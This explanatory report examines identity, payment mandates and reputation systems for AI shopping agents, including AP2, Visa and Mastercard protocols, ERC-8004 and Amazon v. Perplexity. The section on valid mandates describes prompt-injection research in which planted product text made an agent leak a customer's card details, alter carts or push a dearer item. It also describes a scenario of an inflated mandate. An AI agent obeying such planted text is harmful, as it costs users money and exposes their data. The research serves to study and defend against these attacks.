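When AgentCo acts as a trusted agent provider, it shows Ana the mandate on its screen and signs with its own key. This is easier to set up, but the signature proves only that AgentCo says Ana agreed. If Ana denies agreeing, the bank has to decide whether to believe AgentCo. Each shop and wallet also has to decide which providers to trust, whereas one user credential works with any number of agents.

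In a dispute, anyone with the mandates and receipts can check the signatures and recompute the hashes. This should settle whether the shop charged a different price from the one in the mandate. These checks help Ana much less if the agent bought poor shoes that met her conditions, because her mandate then supports the shop. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how to verify the evidence but leaves others to decide the rules for resolving disputes and how long to keep the records.

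The evidence can also name the wrong business. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Mandate* that if Ana buys shoes through a marketplace, the mandate may name only the marketplace. The signed records then omit the seller that set the price and shipped the shoes.

### Visa and Mastercard

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It uses signed web requests like those of Web Bot Auth, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains. Visa also approves agents and keeps a registry of them, according to VentureBeat. The shop therefore learns that Visa has accepted AgentCo, even if it has never dealt with AgentCo before. Visa adds three kinds of information to the request:

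- **Agent intent:** whether the agent wants details of a specific product or wants to buy it.
- **Consumer recognition:** data showing whether the customer has an account or has visited before.
- **Payment information:** optional card data in a form that suits the shop's checkout.

All this comes from the agent, which signs with its own key. As Visa describes them, Ana signs none of the three, so a shop that wanted proof of her 120-dollar limit would also need something like an AP2 mandate. The registry also makes Visa a gatekeeper for agents, much like the companies that keep lists for Web Bot Auth.

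Mastercard's Agent Pay puts more of the control into the payment itself. It launched in April 2025 with "agentic tokens", according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Debuts Agent Pay to Promote ‘Agentic Commerce Future’*. The tokens protect the card data and let Mastercard apply controls to individual transactions. Legal Context Protocol, a website on agent standards, says shops can accept them through their ordinary card fields without new code. This would make Agent Pay much easier for a small shop to adopt than a system that requires shops to check signatures. Mastercard also offers shops a record of purchase data for disputes, including the cart, spending limits and how long the authorisation is valid.

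In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a design closer to AP2, which it developed with Google and planned to build into Agent Pay (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). It has three layers. The card issuer signs a credential that links Ana to her card, Ana signs her instructions and limits, and the agent adds evidence of what it did. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes the specification as a draft, version 0.1. Pico (2026), in *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills*, a post promoting another product, notes that, according to the specification itself, Verifiable Intent can't prove an agent is trustworthy.

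Card payments by agents are still at an early stage, and evidence of their use is thin. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test in 2026. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that Agent Pay transactions are live in Southeast Asia. The Universal Commerce Protocol blog says that Visa had connected its agent payments to ChatGPT by June 2026.

### Agents that buy for companies

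When a company sends an agent, the seller needs to know that the company exists and that someone with the right authority sent the agent. A Legal Entity Identifier alone can't show this, because anyone can copy one. A verifiable LEI credential attaches the code to a cryptographic key through a chain of signatures:

1. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the codes, authorises an issuer.
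2. The issuer checks the company and signs a credential that links its code to its key.
3. The company signs a credential for an employee in a certain role, such as head of purchasing.
4. That employee could then sign a delegation to an agent, for instance to spend up to 50,000 dollars by Friday.

The fraudster who entered a supplier's LEI in his registration with the Agent Name Service would fail this check, because he lacks the supplier's key. McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, reports that GLEIF published a paper in September 2026 on using such credentials for agent payments. The chain depends on credentials being revoked promptly, since a purchasing manager who has left the company may still hold a valid one. The seller also can't use the chain to check whether the company can pay.

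### Valid mandates for the wrong purchase

AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It argues that the conditions in the mandates strictly limit the possible loss. This benefits Ana because her agent still can't spend 300 dollars on one order, even if it reads a malicious page.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, studied what a dishonest merchant can do anyway. They ran Google's sample shopping agent for purchases with the user present, using the small Gemini models that the sample specifies or is due to move to, and put three kinds of text into product descriptions:

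| What the description contained | What the agent did | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to look up another customer's payment methods | Fetched that customer's card details | 90% |
| An instruction to change the cart | Produced a cart with an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | 56% |
| A claim that the cheaper product was discontinued and a dearer one had replaced it | Recommended the dearer product | 73.3% |

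The leaked card details were short descriptions such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full numbers. The agent looks up payment methods before any mandate exists, so no mandate could have prevented the leak. With the altered carts, the sample agent left the list of conditions empty and relied on the user to notice the changes. A signature check can't detect a false claim about stock, because the price in the cart matches the price in the listing.

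Louck and colleagues had refined the wording of the attacks against an undefended agent, so the rates show what a determined merchant can achieve, not how often ordinary listings mislead agents. The false claim worked at least some of the time on all 17 Google models tested, but only 1.2% of the time on one of the two models from other companies. Training can evidently help models resist such claims, but Ana can't easily tell whether her agent's model has had it.

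They also built a defence that ties each lookup of payment methods to the logged-in user and compares the cart with the listing the agent saw. These checks blocked the first two attacks without stopping any honest purchases. To counter false claims, the defence asks the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products, but only if the user hasn't set a budget. If a suitable pair costs 80 dollars and a false claim steers Ana's agent to one for 118, the agent would buy the more expensive pair without asking, because Ana set a limit of 120. Her limit keeps the loss to 38 dollars, but without it she would have been asked to confirm the purchase and might have avoided the loss.

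The signed limit itself may be wrong. Aviv and colleagues built a test system in which a user wants one camera for at most 50 dollars and then leaves the agent to buy it:

1. The operator has updated the sub-agent that compares mandates with the user's request. It now accepts differences that seem to have a good explanation.
2. The merchant's catalogue states that a 50-dollar purchase may need authorisation for up to 80 dollars.
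3. The merchant's price tool returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars and names no recipient. The agent drafts a mandate with a maximum of 80 dollars and no restriction on who gets the money.
4. The approval screen describes a camera expected to cost 50 dollars and presents the higher limit as headroom. The user approves.
5. The merchant charges 80 dollars for the same camera.

Every signature is valid, and the records would support the merchant in a dispute. The attack needs a careless update and a user who doesn't question the explanation, so it is harder to carry out than a false claim about stock. Aviv and colleagues propose that the approval screen show the exact maximum, flag a missing recipient and reject any maximum above the user's own figure. The screen would need to get that figure from Ana directly, since a manipulated agent could misreport it.

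This scenario combines three of the threats in their catalogue. They rated eight of the 48 threats as high risk in at least one system setup, assuming the operator had added no protections. In another high-risk case, a payment company serves many shops from one system and fails to keep their data separate, so one shop can obtain payment tokens meant for a rival's customers.

### What shops learn about the customer

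Shops want to know who sent an agent for marketing as well as fraud prevention. Akamai, which sells bot management, argues that websites lose sales leads when agents visit in place of people. If agents shared information about their users, Akamai says, websites could contact those users and attract them back. Ana may have sent an agent partly to avoid such contact. According to Finextra, the customer data in Visa's protocol may include a loyalty number or an identifier for a device she has used at the shop before. If a shop received either one while her agent was only comparing prices, it could connect the visit to her past purchases and perhaps adjust its offer.

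AP2's mandates support selective disclosure, using the same salted hashes as the SD-Card, so the agent can reveal only the details a verifier needs. Ana's open mandate lists three shops and two models of shoe, but shoes.example would see only its own name and the model it is selling. The trusted surface can add meaningless hashes so that the shop can't count the alternatives. An agent can't get around Ana's conditions by withholding details, because a list of shops with nothing revealed fails the check.

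AP2 also hides her 120-dollar limit from the shop by putting it in the Payment Mandate, because a shop that knew the limit could raise its price to 119 dollars. A shop that processes its own payments might see the limit, but only after it has signed the price.

This privacy is limited for physical goods, since the shop needs a name and an address to deliver the shoes. Even for a download, if Ana's agent uses the same public key in every mandate, two shops that compare records can tell they have the same customer. The agent's software could avoid this by creating a new key pair for each purchase. The credential behind her signature may also look the same each time, so Subramanian and Sengupta recommend BBS signatures, which let a holder prove facts from one credential repeatedly without leaving a value that services can match.

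The hash shared by the two mandates is another link. Investigators can use it to connect Ana's card to the shoes in a dispute, but a shop and a card network could use it to make the same connection at any other time. AP2 leaves any such exchange of data to agreements between the companies.

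## ERC-8004: a public blockchain registry with reputations

Payment mandates can show a shop who sent an agent, but they don't help the agent decide whether to pay an unfamiliar seller. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is meant to help with that decision. Anyone can register an agent on a public ledger without a company's approval, and the agent's customers can review it there.

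The first draft, *ERC-8004* by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), tied each agent to a domain name, but the current version makes the domain optional. Its authors come from the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, reports that the standard has run on Ethereum since January 2026 and has spread to more than twenty networks.

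### The three registries

Each registry is a blockchain contract whose records anyone can read. People and agents write to it from addresses, which are accounts anyone can create by making a key pair.

| Registry | What it stores | Who may write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner and a link to a description file | Anyone can register an agent, but only the owner or a delegate can change its entry |
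| Reputation | Scores, up to two labels for each score, and the reviewer's address | Any address except those of the agent's owner and delegates |
| Validation | Requests to check a piece of work, and results from 0 to 100 | The owner or a delegate asks, and the chosen validator answers |

Developers have launched only the first two. They withdrew the Validation Registry to rework it with specialists in trusted execution environments, according to Singh.

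Suppose Ana's agent finds FitFinder, the shoe-size converter, on Base, a cheaper network built on Ethereum. Before paying, it could do the following:

1. It reads FitFinder's entry and downloads the description file, which may link to an A2A Agent Card and give an address for payments.
2. It picks reviewers and labels, such as "accuracy", and the Reputation Registry returns the average of the matching scores.
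3. It opens any files attached to the reviews and looks for receipts.
4. It checks whether FitFinder's entry has changed hands.

The contract needs a list of reviewers to compute an average, so Ana's agent must already know which reviewers to trust. The Identity Registry doesn't help much with this because, unlike the Agent Name Service, it doesn't check the operator's name or domain.

### The backers' case

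The company that runs an ordinary marketplace can invent good reviews or delete bad ones. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that this is harder on a blockchain because the contract records the address that sent each review and lets only that address withdraw it. A withdrawn review stays visible but is marked as withdrawn.

No company can delete FitFinder's entry either. Its operator could move the agent to a new domain, hosting company or marketplace and keep its number and reviews. This would help, for example, a newcomer that can't meet Cloudflare's traffic requirement.

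Reviews stay on one network, so an agent with a good record on Base starts with no reviews on other networks. Each entry is a token like those used for digital collectibles, so its owner can sell it and its reviews to someone who wants a clean record. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes to link an agent's entries across networks and make the combined identity impossible to sell.

Companies can also regain influence by interpreting the data. Quicknode's website gives less weight to reviews from addresses with little history. If most customers relied on its scores, Quicknode would have much of a gatekeeper's power. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

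### Many registrations, few working agents

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 registered agents and 527,270 reviews on 26 networks on 3 August. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, put registrations above 550,000 by October. Far fewer of these agents seem to work. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three networks up to 13 May:

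| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examines the first 10,000 agents, which 394 owners registered in under eight hours. Only 2,144 had a link to a description file, and 72 of those links led to a readable file. The share of working agents may be even lower, because a file can list a service that no longer responds.

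Many entries are near copies. Among 98,702 agents with usable descriptions, Xiong and colleagues found only 14,530 different descriptions, and the 50 most common covered 77% of these agents. The repetition isn't necessarily fraud, because a platform can register agents in bulk. One platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents and transferred almost all of them to other addresses.

Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments, averaging 5.5 cents each, over 30 days on Base through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services. But x402 doesn't require registration, so this count is weak evidence about the registry. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David reports that about 95% of registered agents on Ethereum were inactive by June. Commenters on that study pointed out that agents may do work that the blockchain doesn't record.

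### How cheaply an owner can fake a reputation

Suppose FitFinder has 10 reviews with an average of 84, and its owner wants to reach 90. The contract accepts almost any number as a score, so a single review of 150 is enough:

(10 × 84 + 150) / 11 = 90

If customers ignored scores above 100, the owner would need six reviews of 100:

(10 × 84 + 6 × 100) / 16 = 90

Xiong and colleagues found that posting a review on Base typically cost $0.0027, so all six would cost less than two cents. The owner can't post them from the address that owns FitFinder, but can post them from a new one. A rival can lower an agent's score the same way. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Using the median would protect against a single extreme score, but not against a majority of fake reviews.

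Honest scores are hard to compare too, because reviewers use the same field for ratings, response times and revenue in dollars. Even under the label "review", some use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100.

Reviewers don't have to show that they were customers. On each of the three networks, at least 98.7% of reviews had neither a payment receipt nor a link to a task. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a review from 12 June that gave agent 55144 on Base a score of 83 after the reviewer had "verified agent presence and responsiveness". Another Quicknode page shows that agent 55140 received the same score and text that day.

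Xiong and colleagues estimated how many reviewers were fake by tracing the address that first sent money to each one and grouping those with a common source. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing their reviews would leave 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents, respectively, with none. An exchange or an app may fund addresses for many unrelated people, so a common source doesn't prove fraud, and these shares are probably upper estimates for this kind of coordination.

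An earlier version of the standard on Ethereum's website limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required reviewers to have the agent's signed permission. The deployed contracts dropped both rules. The permission rule would have blocked reviews from strangers, but not from fake customers the owner had approved.

### Why one party can pass as many

An owner who reviews an agent from many new addresses is carrying out a Sybil attack. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, argued in 2002 that large open systems can't realistically prevent such attacks without a central authority. A computer on a network knows strangers only through their messages. If nobody vouches for them, the only direct way to show that two strangers are different is to set a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. Douceur proved that such tests have four weaknesses:

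- **Unequal resources:** An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants.
- **Separate tests:** If participants take the test at different times, an attacker can pass it under one name and then reuse the same computer for the next.
- **Vouching:** If five existing members can admit a newcomer, an attacker with five accepted identities can admit any number of others.
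- **Uncoordinated members:** If 100 members test newcomers at different times and five have to vouch for each one, an attacker with a single ordinary computer can present a different identity to each group of five and get 20 accepted.

A central authority could solve the problem by giving each party exactly one identity, but ERC-8004 is designed to avoid such an authority. Its only barrier to creating more identities is the network's fee. A party can reuse the same computing power for many identities but must pay the fee for each one, so 1,000 reviews cost 1,000 times as much as one. On Base, 1,000 reviews still cost only about $2.70, plus the cost of funding the addresses.

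### Starting again under a new name

An owner whose agent has bad reviews can abandon the entry and register the same software again. The old reviews stay on the blockchain, but nothing has to link them to the new entry.

Suppose a seller can gain 20 dollars by taking payment in advance and not delivering, after which a bad review ruins its name. If a new entry costs five cents and customers treat newcomers like everyone else, the seller makes $19.95 each time and almost 1,000 dollars in 50 rounds. The fraud stops paying only if:

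registration fee + cost of being a newcomer ≥ gain from the fraud

If the fee is five cents, a newcomer has to lose at least another $19.95. Customers could impose this loss by paying every newcomer a dollar less for each of its first 20 jobs. Honest newcomers would lose the same amount, because customers can't tell them from the returning cheat. If the cheat could defraud five customers before the first bad review appeared, the fee and the lost earnings would have to total $100.

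Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that this burden on newcomers is hard to avoid. In their model, many players repeatedly meet at random, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes. Players can sustain a lot of cooperation if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players. No other equilibrium, meaning an arrangement in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy, sustains significantly more cooperation.

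A $20 fee would let customers trust newcomers immediately, at least not to commit the single fraud in the example. But it would exclude honest sellers who expect to earn less than $20. Based on Jin and colleagues' totals, the average seller on Base received about $7.58 through x402 in 30 days, so the fee would take more than two and a half months of income.

### What the remedies cost

A deposit is cheaper for honest agents than a fee, because they get it back. An attacker also can't use the same 20 dollars to back two agents at once. In *ERC-8004*, the standard's discussion thread, a two-person team describes AgentBond, a system on a test network in which agents lock up money before a job. If an agent fails, the customer gets the money. Two out of three reviewers can settle a dispute, so the system needs honest reviewers. A 20-dollar deposit won't deter a 200-dollar fraud, but large deposits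 would exclude developers with little spare money.

Customers could instead count only reviews with a payment receipt, as Singh recommends. This would exclude people who use free services or pay by card. A dishonest owner could also get receipts by paying their own agent from another address, losing only the fees. And of 669 reviews on Base with an x402 receipt, 668 pointed to payments into the same shared escrow account, so the payment record didn't show which agent had earned the money.

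AgentValve, the design by Zhang and colleagues, limits what fake identities can gain. Each agent sets how much money it trusts certain other agents with, and a payment goes through only if chains of unused trust connect the buyer to the seller. If two honest agents each trust a fraudster with 10 dollars, honest agents can have at most 20 dollars at risk with him at any time, even if he creates 10,000 identities that trust each other without limit. A good review frees the trust that a payment used, and a bad review removes it permanently.

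Approving a typical payment costs 4 to 21 cents at Ethereum's prices. This is a small addition to the price of a pair of shoes, but it is about as much as the average x402 payment, or more. AgentValve also depends on a group of trusted agents to start the network, and new sellers pay one of them for their first connection. This gives the trusted agents some of the power that ERC-8004 was supposed to take away from gatekeepers.

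Proof of a unique human addresses fake reviewers more directly, by allowing each person one identity. Ford and Strauss proposed in 2008 to issue identities at "pseudonym parties", where people appear in person but don't have to give their names. These events take time and money to organise and exclude people who can't attend. World ID and other digital schemes don't need such events but require people to trust an issuer. People could still sell or lend their identities, and companies would need a different credential.

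Such a system could also protect reviewers' privacy. If Ana's agent posts reviews from its usual address, anyone can see which services it uses. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes credentials that hide the reviewer's address but reveal when someone uses a credential twice.

Independent re-execution checks the work instead of the reviewer. One or more validators repeat a job and risk losing a deposit if they lie. Each repetition costs about as much as the original job. AgentChain, another system from the discussion thread, saves money by repeating a job only after somebody disputes it. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which takes 11 rounds for a program with four billion steps. But the customer has to wait at least 24 hours for the dispute period to end, which is too long for most shopping.

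This method doesn't work for many AI agents, because a model may give a different answer the second time, and a validator may not have access to a rented model. It also can't check what happens outside a computer. A validator could repeat FitFinder's size conversion, but couldn't find out whether Ana's shoes had arrived.

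## Whether an agent must identify itself: Amazon v. Perplexity and government schemes

Every agent identity system described so far is voluntary. Operators don't have to register an agent on Ethereum, publish a card for it or sign its web requests. Amazon has sued Perplexity, an American AI company, over an agent that works in Amazon's store without identifying itself. The case has produced the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on agents that use a website on behalf of its customers.

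### An assistant in the customer's account

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI assistant. Suppose Ana uses it on her laptop to buy running shoes from Amazon. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in support of Perplexity, explains which computer does what:

1. Ana logs in to Amazon. The browser keeps her password on the laptop and stores a cookie, a string of characters by which Amazon recognises her later.
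2. She asks the assistant for shoes, and the browser requests a page from Amazon's server.
3. The assistant sends information about the page, including screenshots, to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers work out the next step, such as adding a pair to the cart, and send an instruction back to the laptop.
5. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends the resulting request to Amazon along with Ana's cookie.

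Amazon therefore receives requests labeled as Chrome from Ana's computer, in her account. Nothing in them shows that Perplexity's servers chose the clicks.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity's chief executive, gives Amazon's account of the dispute. In November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, which could make returns difficult. It agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's assistant in customers' accounts and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the assistant. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

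In the letter, dated 31 October 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome, identify the assistant in the store and respect Amazon's decisions about it. Amazon sued on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded its authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

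On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures had collected Facebook users' data with their permission, but the court held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access. On that view, Ana's permission is not enough if Amazon has refused its own. Chesney barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

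### Why the user, and not Perplexity, accesses Amazon

On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. They never reached the question of whether Perplexity had authorisation, because they decided that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers at all. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

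1. To access a computer is to enter it, or a part of it.
2. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this, which means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool, however advanced it may be.
3. Perplexity is a company, but its servers never communicate with Amazon's. They exchange screenshots and instructions with the user's computer.
4. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers.
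5. The user's browser contacts Amazon, so the user is the one who accesses it, with the assistant's help.

The judges distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*, in which the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and on Amazon's reading a shopper who switched on the assistant might be guilty of aiding unauthorised access.

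The judges rejected the California claim for the same reason, but this part of the ruling seems less secure. California's definition of access includes instructing a computer and causing input to it, and Perplexity's servers arguably do both through Ana's browser. The judges answered that the law still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

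The Ninth Circuit also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract, since it consisted largely of claims that Perplexity's assistant might miss the best price or product, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

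The judges confined the ruling to access under these two laws and to the facts before them. They left open whether a company would be liable if it had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the judges did not decide whether Amazon had shown the required $5,000 in losses. Because they were reviewing a preliminary injunction, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

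The decision is a sensible reading of an anti-hacking law, because the alternative would have put ordinary shoppers at risk. But the test depends on the route the messages take, not on who makes the decisions. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers and made the same clicks with the same consent from Ana, a court might well reach the opposite result. WSGR Data Advisor therefore advises operators to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their agents use. This gives operators a legal reason to build agents that share the user's IP address, which are the hardest kind to recognise.

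### The arguments on each side

Amazon's best argument, which does not depend on hacking law, is its statement that a business offering to buy things from another company's shop should do so openly and accept a refusal, as food delivery apps and online travel agencies do. Concealment also makes security harder. Kaba cites reports that attackers could trick Comet into stealing data or falling for phishing. If Amazon knew which sessions involved Comet, it could watch or suspend them after such a report. Amazon can also say that it follows its own rule. Its Buy for Me feature, which shops on other companies' sites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*.

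Perplexity regards the assistant as the customer's own software. Browsers already fill in addresses and card numbers, and in its view the assistant extends this kind of help at the customer's request. EFF's brief, which Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined, warns that if websites could use the threat of prosecution to control which tools visitors use, they could block password managers, screen readers for blind people, and tools that compare their prices with competitors' prices.

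If the assistant identified itself, Amazon could exclude it and almost certainly would. In September 2026, Amazon's robots.txt file disallowed 99 named agents from the entire site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Amazon also has a financial reason to prefer human visitors, because agents can skip sponsored listings. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

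These arguments make a stronger case for letting Ana use an agent than for letting it identify itself as Chrome. Amazon's security argument is a better reason for Amazon to know about the agent than to exclude it. A rule that required agents to identify themselves and large shops to admit them on reasonable terms would address the strongest argument on each side. Courts can't derive such a rule from an anti-hacking law, so it would probably take legislation.

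### Contracts, other claims and blocking

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. But the terms bind the customer. If Ana sends an agent that conceals itself, she breaks the contract, although she probably can't see or change what the agent writes in its requests. Amazon could close her account and perhaps sue her.

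In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could also bring hacking claims against users, now that they count as the ones who access its site. He sees no easy answer, because if a site's terms had full legal force, people would risk liability on any site whose rules they had not read, but if the terms had none, owners could not rely on the law to keep out visitors they had clearly refused.

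Amazon has several other ways to pursue an agent's maker or its users:

| Claim | Whom Amazon could sue | What it would broadly have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Customers, and anyone else who accepted its terms | The agent broke the terms |
| Tortious interference | The maker | The maker knowingly caused customers to break their contracts |
| Trespass to chattels | The maker | The agent interfered with Amazon's servers and caused harm |
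| Circumvention, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | The maker | The maker got around a technical barrier that protects copyrighted material |

A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held that the data company hiQ had probably not broken the CFAA by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a lower court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Perplexity managed its own Amazon accounts in 2024, so Amazon may be able to argue that Perplexity also accepted Amazon's terms.

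Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August decision, and the court refused on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. It accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December she had dismissed some claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the assistant reaches Amazon by a different route on those devices, the August reasoning may not protect Perplexity there.

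Amazon can also block the agents it can recognise. On 20 September it blocked Muse, the personal agent Meta had launched twelve days earlier, and showed shoppers a notice that an unauthorised agent violated terms they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse uses these details from secure storage without seeing them. A robots.txt rule would not have worked, because it has to name an agent's user-agent string and Meta publishes none for Muse. Meta has since begun to sign some of Muse's requests.

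Muse runs its browser on a virtual machine, so Meta's computers, not the shopper's, seem to contact Amazon. Amazon may therefore have a stronger hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity. Amazon has declined to comment on legal action. By contrast, Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, lets Muse complete purchases.

### Government schemes and the EU's Article 50

The court case concerns one shop's rules. Governments could set rules for all shops and agents, but the American work so far is voluntary. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on how organisations could apply existing identity standards, such as OAuth, to their software agents. NIST cannot make private companies follow its guidance, and a company can meet every recommendation for its internal agents and still send an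 agent to Amazon that doesn't identify itself.

China has a national standard for connecting agents to one another, which includes an identity system, and Estonia has a plan for agent identities. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or only recommended, but a recommended one can become unavoidable in practice if regulators or large platforms insist on it. Estonians already use state-issued digital identities to log in to public services and sign documents. If an agent's credential were linked to one of these, a shop could confirm that a real person stood behind the agent, which it can't do from a domain name or an operator's signature. But the state might be able to learn where people send their agents, depending on how shops check the credential.

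In the European Union, the draft specification for the Agent Name Service claims that Article 50 of the AI Act points toward mandatory agent identity. The article's text gives this little support. It contains four main duties:

- Providers must design systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output, in a form that software can read, as artificial.
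- Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must disclose this, with some exceptions.

When Ana's agent sends an order to a shop's server, no natural person receives it, so the first duty does not seem to apply. It would apply if the agent telephoned the shop and spoke to an employee, but the employee would only have to be told that the caller was an AI system. The article doesn't require the agent to give its name, its operator or its principal, and it doesn't create a registry of agents. The second duty comes closest to what the draft suggests, because it requires a machine-readable mark. But the mark only has to show that the text is artificial, so every agent could use the same one.

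Article 49 of the AI Act does require providers to register most kinds of high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, in an EU database. This is a better precedent for an agent registry, but it covers products that companies put on the market rather than each agent that someone runs, and the high-risk list does not include ordinary shopping.

### A registered company behind each agent

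Arbel and colleagues go much further in *How to Count AIs*. They propose that agents act through A-corps, company-like entities with human owners and AI managers, and that a public registry list every A-corp.

Suppose the agent that buys Ana's shoes belongs to an A-corp called Shopper 12. The agent signs the order with Shopper 12's certificate, and the shop looks up Shopper 12 in the registry. If the agent orders forty pairs and refuses to pay, the shop can sue Shopper 12 without finding out which copy of the model placed the order, or whether several worked together. The owners on record provide thin identity, meaning a human behind each act. Shopper 12 itself provides thick identity, because it persists while its models and sub-agents change. It can also lose money, so a penalty might influence how its AI managers behave.

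The shop can recover no more than Shopper 12 owns. People have long used companies with few assets to avoid paying debts, and a company can be cheap to form, as Carroll's "Stripe, Inc" showed. Lawmakers could require each A-corp to hold a minimum sum or buy insurance. A high minimum would protect shops but shut out students and hobbyists. Deposits create the same problem for sellers on ERC-8004.

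Certificates also don't cover the cases where victims most need help. An agent that runs a telephone scam has no reason to sign its calls, so none would count as the acts of an A-corp, and the police would have to trace the scammer by ordinary means. The proposal would work best if shops, banks and telephone companies turned away agents without certificates, which would make registration compulsory for anyone who wanted their agent to do business.

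### Should registration be compulsory?

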